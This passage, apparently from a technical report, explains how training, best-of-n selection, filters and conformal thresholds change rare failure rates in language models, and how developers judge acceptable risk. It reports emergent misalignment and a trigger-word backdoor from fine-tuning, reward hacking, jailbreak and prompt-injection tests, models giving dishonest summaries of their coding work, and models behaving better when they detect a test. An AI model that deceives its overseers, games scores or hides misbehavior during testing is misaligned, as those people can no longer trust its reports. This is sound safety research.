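Z doesn't depend on q, so the objective is highest when KL(q, t) is zero, which happens only if q equals t. Ideal training therefore multiplies each output's probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists and control theorists knew this result before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. Dorman and colleagues used the same kind of tilt to make rare outputs common.

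Suppose 10% of a model's responses are unacceptable, and their reward/β is 10 lower than that of the acceptable ones. Training multiplies the odds of an unacceptable response by e⁻¹⁰:

0.1/0.9 × e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.000005

The failure rate falls from 10% to about 5 in a million. A gap of 20 would reduce it to about 2 in 10 billion, but no finite gap reduces it to zero, because the exponential is always positive. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that as β shrinks, the ideal result approaches the "filtered model", which is the starting model with every unacceptable output removed and the other probabilities scaled up in proportion.

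The same formula shows how much the scorer's errors matter. Suppose the scorer rates one in 1,000 unacceptable responses as acceptable. These misrated responses made up 100 per million of the original outputs, and training slightly increases their share, to 111 per million. The total failure rate is then 116 per million, nearly all of it from misrated responses, so widening the gap would hardly reduce it.

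### Where real training departs from the ideal

Standard training methods learn from responses that the current model produces. As bad outputs become rarer, the model has fewer of them to learn from, so progress slows. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* demonstrated this on a small model, DistilGPT2, with one prompt and two-token answers. In this setting, the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Standard training lowered that probability quickly at first, then made little further progress.

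Real models also can't represent every distribution, so training may produce a model quite different from the ideal. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate model gives valid outputs 93% of the time, in nearly the same proportions as the filtered model. Another gives valid outputs 98% of the time, but 88% of its outputs are the same answer. When β is small enough, the repetitive model scores higher on the objective. This is one explanation for why many trained models give a narrow range of answers. Some developers drop the penalty altogether, in which case a model that always repeats one valid answer gets the same score as the filtered model.

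Risk may also fall less on the riskiest prompts than on typical ones. In one experiment by Schwarzer and Niekum, with a model that had to keep a password secret, training lowered the median prompt's risk by a factor of more than a million but lowered the riskiest prompt's risk by a smaller factor.

### Training directly against rare bad outputs

The researchers who demonstrated the slowdown in DistilGPT2 also proposed a remedy, called RePULSe. It trains a second model to produce the main model's bad outputs, by aiming for a distribution in which low-reward responses are more common. Each training step then combines two adjustments:

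1. The main model writes responses, and ordinary reward training makes the better ones more likely.
2. The second model writes responses, the method weights them by how well they fit the low-reward distribution, and the main model learns to make them less likely.

The second model keeps learning as the main model changes, so it can still find bad outputs after the main model has almost stopped producing them. The method applies importance sampling to training. In the two-token test, RePULSe reduced the probability of a swear word far below the level that standard training reached, with almost the same average reward.

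The researchers then trained two chat models, with 135 million and about one billion parameters, on 20,000 prompts. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and bad outputs, although it made only half as many updates to the main model. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with optimized nonsense text, but this test used only ten prompts. The researchers counted an output as bad if the reward model scored it below a threshold, and the same reward model guided the training, so the results don't include failures that the reward model misses. The method may also work less well on a model that is already very safe, because the second model will have few bad outputs to learn from. It also creates a security risk, since the second model is trained to be harmful and someone could steal it.

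### When training increases the failure rate

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can cause failures on prompts unrelated to that data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the text never mentioned. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

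Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learns from the intent that the answers seem to reveal. The size of the effect also depends on the test. Their main test had only eight questions, and the model gave misaligned answers more often when asked to write them as Python code. They also trained a model to misbehave only when the prompt contained a trigger word.

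For a broader test, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the problem. They measured eight kinds of misbehavior with 3,202 test items and left out items from the same field as the training data. They report each change as a share of the largest possible increase:

shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

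A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, is a shift of 0.5. These are the averages over the datasets:

| Model | Average shift, all behaviors | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

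Models that learned good answers to the same prompts hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the shifts. The two newest models changed least, but this isn't clear evidence that newer models are safer to fine-tune. The fine-tuning method reached the attention layers in only a quarter of Qwen3.8-27B, which may explain why that model barely changed. Ministral-3-14B, which changed most, also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misbehavior may be incompetence. The researchers fine-tuned each model only once per dataset.

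A single failure rate can hide many of the ways fine-tuning changes a model's behavior. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one behavior differed by more than 0.20. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged a score of zero on the eight questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. A developer who fine-tunes a model for a narrow purpose therefore needs to repeat the safety tests for many kinds of failure.

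*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces emergent misalignment to a few directions in a model's activations that exist before any fine-tuning. These directions loosely resemble the ill-behaved component in Behavior Expectation Bounds. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. Editing the weights after fine-tuning did not remove the misalignment. Domingues and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which some remedies only hid the misalignment: the models passed standard tests but still misbehaved in certain contexts.

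### Making the outputs less varied

After finding that "unlearned" models still leaked information when sampled, Scholten and colleagues tried to make sampled answers behave more like the greedy one. Their method adds two terms to the usual training loss for unlearning:

loss = unlearning loss + λ₁ × entropy on questions to forget + λ₂ × entropy on other questions

Entropy here measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, averaged over the answer. The weight λ₁ is positive, so training makes answers to the forbidden questions less varied. The weight λ₂ is slightly negative, which keeps other answers varied.

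They combine this with adaptive temperature. The software averages the probability of the most likely token over the response and sets the temperature to 0 if the average is above a threshold. Because training has made the model very confident on forbidden questions, this mostly affects its responses to those questions.

In tests on facts about invented authors, increasing λ₁ brought the variation in leakage close to zero, with little effect on the model's general usefulness. Answers to unrelated questions stayed about as varied as before, as long as λ₂ was negative enough.

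Less variety is safer only if the most likely answer is acceptable. If a model gives one particular dangerous answer 60% of the time, greedy decoding will normally raise that to 100%. Training for low entropy should therefore come after or alongside training that makes the most likely answer safe.

### Choosing the best of several responses

In best-of-n selection, the software draws n responses from the model and returns the one with the highest score. This needs no further training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that it also can't produce anything the model couldn't have produced by itself. It can, however, make a rare output much more common.

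Suppose each response has a probability r of being unacceptable. If the score always ranks acceptable responses higher, the software returns an unacceptable one only when all n are unacceptable, which has probability rⁿ. If the score always ranks unacceptable responses higher, one among the n is enough, and the probability is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≤ n × r

With r at 10% and n at 4, the failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.01% to 34%, depending on the score.

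The upper limit of n times the original risk holds for any score, however bad. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) describes a case that comes very close to it. A model has one safe output and one rare unsafe output, and a safety filter wrongly passes the unsafe one, which also has the higher reward score. The software then returns the unsafe output whenever it appears among the n draws. If its original probability is one in 10,000, the results are:

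| Responses drawn | Chance of returning the unsafe output | Limit of n × r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% |

The KL divergence between selected and original outputs is a common measure of how far selection changes a model, but it can stay small even when selection makes a rare failure common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* quotes a bound of ln n − (n − 1)/n on this divergence when the highest-scoring of n outputs is selected. For n = 1,000, the bound is only 5.9, yet a failure that occurs in one in 1,000 original outputs could occur in 63% of selected outputs if the score favors it.

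### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is a more cautious version of the same idea. It chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction f of responses, in proportion to how often the model produces them, rather than returning the highest-scoring one. This makes each response in that fraction 1/f times as likely as before and excludes all others, so the probability of an unacceptable response is at most r/f.

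In practice, the software can draw n responses and return a random one of the top k. If a fraction r of the model's responses are unacceptable, then on average n × r of the draws are unacceptable. Even if all of these reach the top k, the chance of returning one is at most n × r / k. Best-of-n is the case where k is 1. If r is one in 10,000, the best of 100 could be unacceptable up to 1% of the time, and a random choice from the top 10 of 100 up to 0.1% of the time. Drawing 10,000 responses and choosing from the top 1,000 keeps the limit at 0.1%, but the limit for the best of 10,000 is 100%.

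### Optimizing hard against an imperfect score

Pushing for the highest possible score can be dangerous because a score that is right on average can still be badly wrong about a few unusual outputs, and selection favors outputs with extreme scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) argues that developers usually check reward models on typical responses, which a best-of-n search with a large n rarely returns. Errors among the highest scores determine whether selection can make the results worse.

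*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common pattern in which true quality rises as selection becomes stronger, then falls past a point called the hacking threshold. Quality can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover, so a developer has to measure it at several selection strengths, with a judge other than the score used to select outputs.

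Training can amplify a scoring error much more than selection does. Suppose a model originally produces an unacceptable output with probability one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly gives that output a reward/β 10 higher than any other output's. Best-of-16 selection would return it at most 16 times in a million. Ideal reward training would multiply its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the model would produce it about 2.2% of the time.

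However, the limits for selection are often too loose to be useful. If a model fails 10% of the time, the limit for the best of 16 is 160%, which is uninformative because no failure rate can exceed 100%. With a reasonably good score, the actual failure rate may be far below the limit. The limits also multiply any uncertainty about the model's original failure rate. After 3,000 responses without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the original rate is at most 0.1%, so the limit for the best of 16 is 1.6%.

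The limits are even weaker for agents that select at every step. A quantilizer choosing from the top tenth of actions at each of ten steps can make a particular harmful sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely. Choosing among complete runs would keep the factor at 10, but this is practical only if the agent can try the runs without real consequences. These limits are most useful when failures are very rare, the score is unreliable and the selection is mild.

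### What a filter removes

A filter checks each response and blocks the ones it considers unacceptable. If the original failure rate is r, the filter's detection rate is d and its false-alarm rate is a, then

failures that get through = r × (1 − d)

acceptable responses lost = (1 − r) × a

both as shares of all responses. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, measured these rates for several judges on labeled responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The table applies two of the results, and one invented filter, to the earlier three-prompt example, in which 124 of every 100,000 responses were unacceptable.

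| Filter | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Failures left per 100,000 | Acceptable responses lost per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 124 | 0 |
| CalibEval, a small trained judge | 94.4% | 5.8% | 6.9 | 5,793 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 99.6% | 41.4% | 0.5 | 41,349 |
| Invented filter | 90% | 0.1% | 12.4 | 100 |

CalibEval would cut the failure rate by a factor of 18 but would block about 49 acceptable responses for every unacceptable one. GPT-5 would block so many acceptable responses that the chatbot would be nearly useless. Both would probably block far fewer acceptable responses in practice, because half the labeled responses in the test were unsafe, and the safe ones were probably harder to judge than an ordinary answer, such as how to descale a kettle. Some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms may also be labeling errors in the dataset.

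The best filter therefore depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A developer may accept many false alarms to block instructions that could help someone make a nerve agent. For mild rudeness, even the hypothetical filter might be too strict.

If the software replaces a blocked response by drawing new ones until one passes, users receive the model's own distribution restricted to responses that the filter accepts. If the filter were perfect, this would be Dymetman's filtered model. With CalibEval, 7.4 of every 100,000 delivered responses would be unacceptable.

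A second filter with the same detection rate would leave only 0.3% of failures if the two filters made independent errors. In practice, they are likely to miss many of the same responses, especially if their training data is similar.

### Estimating the risk partway through a response

Most filters judge text the model has already written. ProbGuard, built by Huang and colleagues, instead estimates how likely the rest of a response is to be unsafe, so the software can stop the response early.

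In the bleach example, the risk of an unacceptable output is 1.9% before the model writes anything. The risk falls to zero if the first token is "No", but rises to 10% if it is "Well" and to 100% if it is "Yes". A filter for partial outputs has to estimate these risks. If it can only label "Well" as safe or unsafe, it can't express a 10% risk.

To create training examples, the researchers stopped models after 5 to 15 tokens and sampled 16 continuations from each stopping point. CalibEval judged the completed responses, and ProbGuard was trained to predict the risk, defined as the share judged unsafe. ProbGuard receives the prompt and the 50 most likely tokens at each step with their probabilities, and converts each set into a weighted average of the tokens' embeddings. Its prediction can therefore reflect a likely "Yes" even if the model happened to sample "No". It also works with different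 models without access to their activations.

On one set of prompts for Qwen3-8B, ProbGuard's predictions had an average squared error of 0.014, compared with 0.115 for the best existing filter. Part of this advantage is unsurprising, since Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard to make these predictions and the other filters were built for different tasks.

They also tested six kinds of jailbreak attack, which try to get around a model's safety training, on two sets of 100 harmful prompts. Each filter saw only the first ten steps of Qwen3-8B's response. These are the average success rates of the attacks:

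| Filter | AdvBench prompts | HarmBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 37.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| ProbGuard, 8 billion parameters | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| ProbGuard, 0.6 billion parameters | 2.8% | 2.8% |

No single attack succeeded against the largest ProbGuard on more than one of 100 prompts. With so few prompts, an attack that succeeded once could still have a true success rate as high as 4.7%. The attack test also used only harmful prompts, so it doesn't measure how many harmless responses ProbGuard would stop.

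ProbGuard is better suited to common failures than to rare ones. If the true risk from some stopping point is 1%, all 16 continuations will be safe 85% of the time, and the training example will then show a risk of zero. A filter trained on such examples may be very good at stopping successful attacks but poor at distinguishing a risk of one in 1,000 from one in a million.

### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

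Any filter that gives a risk score needs a threshold. Conformal methods choose one from labeled examples in a way that guarantees a limit on the average failure rate, even if the score is poor. *CORA* (2026) does this for agents that operate phone apps. The agent carries out an action if its risk score is at or below the threshold, and otherwise the system intervenes. With n labeled examples and a target rate of α, the method picks the highest threshold for which

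(harmful actions allowed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 examples and a target of 1%, the threshold can let through up to nine harmful actions, because (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 1%. The extra 1 in the numerator accounts for the chance that the next action is harmful. For a target of one in 100,000, a tester would need at least 99,999 examples, and with exactly that many the threshold could let through no harmful actions. Conformal methods therefore still need large samples when failures are rare.

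The guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of examples, so one unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too lenient. The guarantee also limits harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions. If the target is 1% and the agent carries out only half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of the actions it takes could be harmful.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee that limits, with a stated confidence, the average error among the outputs that pass. Its method starts with the strictest threshold and relaxes it step by step, stopping when the observed error plus a safety margin exceeds the target. In the standard version, the margin is √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)), where m is the number of examples that pass and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For a 1% target at 95% confidence, about 18,400 examples would have to pass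 with no errors.

A guarantee can also make answers less helpful to users. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses a threshold to decide when to replace a helpful model's choice with that of a "guardian" that always picks the least harmful answer. On the PKU-SafeRLHF data, the helpful model's answers were on average 0.676 points more severe than the safer alternative, on a scale from 0 to 3. With a limit of 0.30, the method sent about 72% of requests to the guardian, cutting safety violations by half and keeping 63% of the helpfulness.

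Some conformal methods delete doubtful claims from a response and then have a language model rewrite what is left, which can introduce new errors. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead changes the sampling distribution to make reliable responses more likely.

These guarantees, like those for judges, hold only while new cases come from the same source as the labeled examples. They no longer hold if an attacker learns how the filter works and changes tactics.

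## Deciding whether a measured failure rate is acceptable

Every further round of training or filtering costs money, causes delay or blocks harmless answers, so at some point a developer has to decide that a failure rate is low enough. The developer can't decide this from the rate alone, because some failures do far more harm than others.

### From a failure rate to expected harm

For one kind of failure, over a given period:

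expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × average harm per failure

The uses a developer counts should be of the same kind as those on which the failure rate was measured. If a tester measured the rate on requests for help with weapons, the developer should count only those requests, not all traffic. Each kind of failure needs its own calculation, because a rude reply does far less harm than instructions for making a nerve agent.

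The numbers in these two examples are invented. A needless refusal wastes ten cents' worth of the user's time. An answer that helps with a chemical weapon does $100,000 of harm on average, assuming that one such answer in 10,000 leads to an attack costing $1 billion.

| | Needless refusal | Help with a chemical weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant uses per day | 100 million | 10,000 |
| Test result | 50 failures in 100,000 | 0 failures in 100,000 |
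| Harm per failure | $0.10 | $100,000 |
| Expected daily harm at the estimated rate | $5,000 | $0 |
| 95% upper limit on the rate | 63 per 100,000 | 3 per 100,000 |
| Expected daily harm at the upper limit | $6,300 | $30,000 |

For refusals, the two harm figures are close enough that the developer would probably make the same decision with either. For weapons, the estimate of zero is almost useless. If the true rate were one in a billion, the test would nearly always find no failures, and the expected harm would be $1 a day. But the test can't rule out an expected harm of $30,000 a day, which corresponds to about a 1% chance of an attack each year. The decision therefore depends on the upper limit, which a larger test can lower. A million responses with no failures would bring it down to $3,000 a day.

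The upper limit is deliberately cautious. Someone who thought every failure rate was equally likely before the test would now expect a rate of about one in 100,000 on average, or $10,000 a day.

The harm per failure is often less certain than the failure rate. If one answer in 100 led to an attack, instead of the assumed one in 10,000, the upper figure would be $3 million a day, and sampling more outputs from the model would not reveal the error.

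### A tolerable rate for each kind of failure

One approach is to set a maximum rate for each kind of failure in advance, as civil aviation does. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and they consider the requirement reasonable.

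The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. If a service answers a billion messages a day and its developer accepts a 10% chance of one catastrophic answer in a year, the tolerable rate is about one in 3.5 trillion messages.

A limit set in advance is harder to loosen after a disappointing result, and setting it requires the developer to state how much use it expects. But the developer has to lower the limit as use grows, since twice the traffic at the same failure rate does twice the harm. Developers can also weaken the limit by dividing failures into more categories. Twenty categories with a limit of 10 failures per 100,000 each allow 200 per 100,000 in total.

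The unit of the failure rate also matters. Littlewood and Strigini recommend a rate per hour for a system in continuous control and a rate per demand for an emergency system that acts only when something else goes wrong. For a chatbot, a rate per response understates the risk from a determined attacker, who can keep trying. In one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives simulated attackers n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them.

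### Outcomes that must never happen

The Alignment Research Center defines catastrophic behavior as behavior that must never occur in the real world, which makes its tolerable rate zero. One advantage of this definition is that evaluators don't have to guess a tiny probability and an enormous harm and then multiply them. Either guess could be wrong by a factor of 1,000, which could reverse the decision.

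Taken literally, however, the rule would prevent the release of any ordinary language model, since random sampling gives almost every response some probability. In practice it tends to become "no release if a test finds a single failure", which is stricter when the test is larger.

Zero tolerance works better as a rule about what a model is able to do than as a required failure rate. A company that will not accept the loss of its customer database can deny the agent permission to delete it.

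### Comparison with the previous model

A developer could instead require each new model to fail no more often than the last one. This is much easier to check, because a flaw in the test or the judge often affects both models similarly. Developers' reports rely heavily on such comparisons. In indirect prompt injection, for example, text from a third party contains instructions meant to hijack an agent. OpenAI found that resistance to these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so the failure rate fell by a factor of 18.

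But the previous model may have been a poor standard. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves about one dishonest summary in 22.

Whether a failure rate looks acceptable also depends on which model the developer compares it with and which failure the developer measures. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 was better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures but worse than recent models from its more capable Opus and Mythos classes. In cybersecurity tests with the coding agent Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

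Total harm can rise even when the failure rate falls. If the rate halves while use triples, the number of failures rises by half. A more capable model may also do more damage each time it fails. Astra failed less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in many tests, but it was OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

### Comparison with people

If a model replaces a person, the relevant question may be whether it makes fewer serious mistakes than the person does. Littlewood and Strigini gave robotic surgery as an example. Human surgeons fail fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk, and it might operate where no surgeon could. Under this standard, a company would not withhold a useful system merely because it is imperfect.

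Comparing a model with people requires human error rates on the same tasks, which are often unavailable. The number of conversations also matters. If a telephone adviser gives dangerous advice in two of every 1,000 calls, and a chatbot does so in one of every 1,000 conversations but handles ten times as many, the chatbot gives five times as many dangerous answers. Whether this is worse depends on what the extra users would have done without it. Human mistakes also vary more than those of a model, whose copies all share the same weaknesses, so an attacker who finds a weakness can exploit it in every copy.

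Comparing a model's failure rate with a human's makes little sense for misuse. A chatbot that helps people make nerve agents less often than a corrupt chemist would is still dangerous, because many more people have access to the chatbot than to such a chemist.

### What system cards report

Developers publish many failure rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, but few of these rates fit the expected-harm formula. In its main content-safety tests of Astra, OpenAI used the kind of challenging prompts it had compared with replays, and ran the model without its product filters. The company warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. It also advises against comparing them with rates in older system cards, because its policies, graders and data change. In a later revision of the card, it added that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across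 settings.

The replay forecasts come much closer to a rate in real use, though they can't measure the rarest failures.

Some published figures instead describe the drawbacks of safeguards. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it sent requests on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. Anthropic writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that it tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. It accepted these false alarms to release the model sooner. The figure doesn't show how many dangerous requests got through.

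### What safety frameworks use as thresholds

Safety frameworks describe how companies manage the most serious risks. Their thresholds mostly concern what a model can do, not how often it fails.

In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The company sorts models into three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and loss of control. For example, a model reaches the second tier for chemical and biological weapons if it can give novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 could. More capable models need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's approach to a fourth risk, harmful manipulation, is still exploratory and has no tiers.

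OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for most of these risks, and will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". But its criteria for accepting risk include no maximum failure rate or maximum probability of disaster. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm and the strength of the safeguards, and adds safety margins. For example, it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is a "holistic judgment". An earlier OpenAI document, the *Preparedness Framework*, is similarly flexible in requiring developers to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a highly capable model before deployment.

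Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary and relies on periodic Risk Reports, which assess the danger from the company's models, taking its safeguards into account. The conclusions are mostly in words rather than numbers. In a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk that autonomous misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Without numbers, readers can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

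The August report also shows that a risk estimate can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the model's outputs. According to rud.is, Anthropic revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed. Sampling more of the model's responses would not have revealed the gap.

One argument for verbal standards is that a precise limit could give false confidence when nobody can measure the risk to within a factor of 100. But words like "acceptable" and "sufficiently" let a company decide what they mean after it has seen the results. Companies could reduce this freedom by publishing numerical limits for the common failures they can already measure, and keep using judgment for the rest.

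Companies still seem far from agreeing on a threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal under which developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing agreed limits. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but has not set the exact threshold.

### How a safety case uses a rate

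*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organized argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The approach comes from older safety-critical industries. A safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A failure rate is usually evidence for one of the smaller claims.

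For example, a developer's main claim might be that its chatbot will help with a chemical weapon at most once a year. If the chatbot gets 10,000 dangerous requests a day, the upper limit of 3 failures per 100,000 from the earlier test means it could fail up to about 110 times a year. A filter that blocks 90% of harmful answers would reduce that to about 11. To support the claim, the developer would have to cut the number further, perhaps by suspending accounts after repeated attempts, and provide evidence that this works.

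Multiplying the rates assumes that the filter catches 90% of the particular answers that get past the model's training. Littlewood and Strigini describe why such assumptions fail. Two programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, even if separate teams write them independently. Suppose 1% of requests are difficult, and a model and a filter each fail on a random half of these and on nothing else. Each fails on 0.5% of all requests. If the failures were independent, both would fail on 0.0025% of requests, but they actually both fail on 0.25%, which is a hundred times higher.

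OpenAI wants structured safety documents before it continues its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The guidelines depend more on procedure than on numbers. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument. The training team has to respond, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time.

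### Outside evaluators and the law

Outside evaluators mostly examine a developer's evidence and reasoning instead of applying a pass mark. METR, for example, independently reviewed Anthropic's trial report. Under Anthropic's current rules, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. A reviewer can also discount a favorable result, as Apollo did when it declined to treat Astra's low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence of alignment.

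California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on January 1, 2026. According to TensorFeed, its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a documented process for assessing and reducing risk, according to OpenAI. Neither sets a maximum failure rate for a model's outputs, so developers still choose what rate to accept.

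### Why testing alone can't establish very low rates

Safety engineers faced the same difficulty with aircraft software more than 30 years ago. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a program with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated how long a test would take, on average, to produce one failure:

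| Copies running at once | Expected length of the test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different route. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the tester has no other information, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of another thousand without one is therefore only 50%. Hubinger's result for a model that behaves acceptably throughout training is almost the same.

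Finding and fixing faults helps less and less, because the faults that cause failures most often appear first. In one command and control system, the average time between failures rose by a factor of 3.7 while the total testing time grew by a factor of 11.7. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the tester has to rebuild confidence in the repaired program.

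### Combining testing with other evidence

The usual reply is that testing is only one source of confidence, and that engineers can also cite a company's record, a proof that the design has certain properties, backup systems or a history of small changes to a trusted product. Standards bodies partly accept this argument. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software while recognizing that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

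Littlewood and Strigini agreed that combining evidence supports stronger claims, but not claims strong enough for an airliner. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 92%, far below the confidence required. A proof also leaves doubt, because it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

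In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the argument and denied that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The failure rate that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence. They also noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, which shifts the doubt to whether the program that checks the results is correct.

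### How far the argument applies to AI models

For common failures, the argument hardly applies. Developers can easily measure a misbehavior that occurs 35 times in 100,000 responses.

Testing a chatbot for catastrophic failures may not be much easier than testing an aircraft. Thousands of copies can answer test prompts at once, but real use produces responses just as fast. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 3.5 trillion, a tester would need about ten trillion responses without such a failure, equal to 28 years of traffic for the service with a billion messages a day. Whatever the size of the service, being 95% confident that the chance of a failure in some period is at most 10% requires testing about 28 times as many responses as the service will produce in that period.

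Language models have one advantage over the software of 1993. An ordinary program only passes or fails on a given input, while a language model also provides the probability of each response, which makes importance sampling possible. So far, importance sampling works best for a single prompt and a small model, and it doesn't remove the uncertainty about which prompts the model will receive.

In most other respects, the problem is harder for AI. Aircraft software has a detailed specification, whereas a judge of chatbot answers has to interpret rules that reasonable people read differently. An AI model may also behave better when it detects a test, which an autopilot doesn't do. The evidence from small changes is weaker too, because retraining can alter a model's behavior on unrelated prompts, as the experiments with insecure code showed. Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will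 never produce a given kind of harmful answer. An engineer may be able to prove a similar guarantee for a simple control outside the model, such as a missing permission, which is a good reason to rely on such controls to prevent the worst outcomes.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that society could use such systems with limited confidence, refuse to use them, or set less demanding requirements at first. They regarded the last option as a socio-political decision about acceptable risk, a fact that technical evidence shouldn't disguise. AI developers already release models in stages. OpenAI, for instance, restricted Astra's use inside the company before giving more staff access. A limited release can provide evidence from real use. If 1% of the billion daily messages went to a new model for 30 days and reliable monitoring found no catastrophic failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on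 the failure rate would be one in 100 million messages. At full scale, a failure rate at that limit would still mean ten failures a day.
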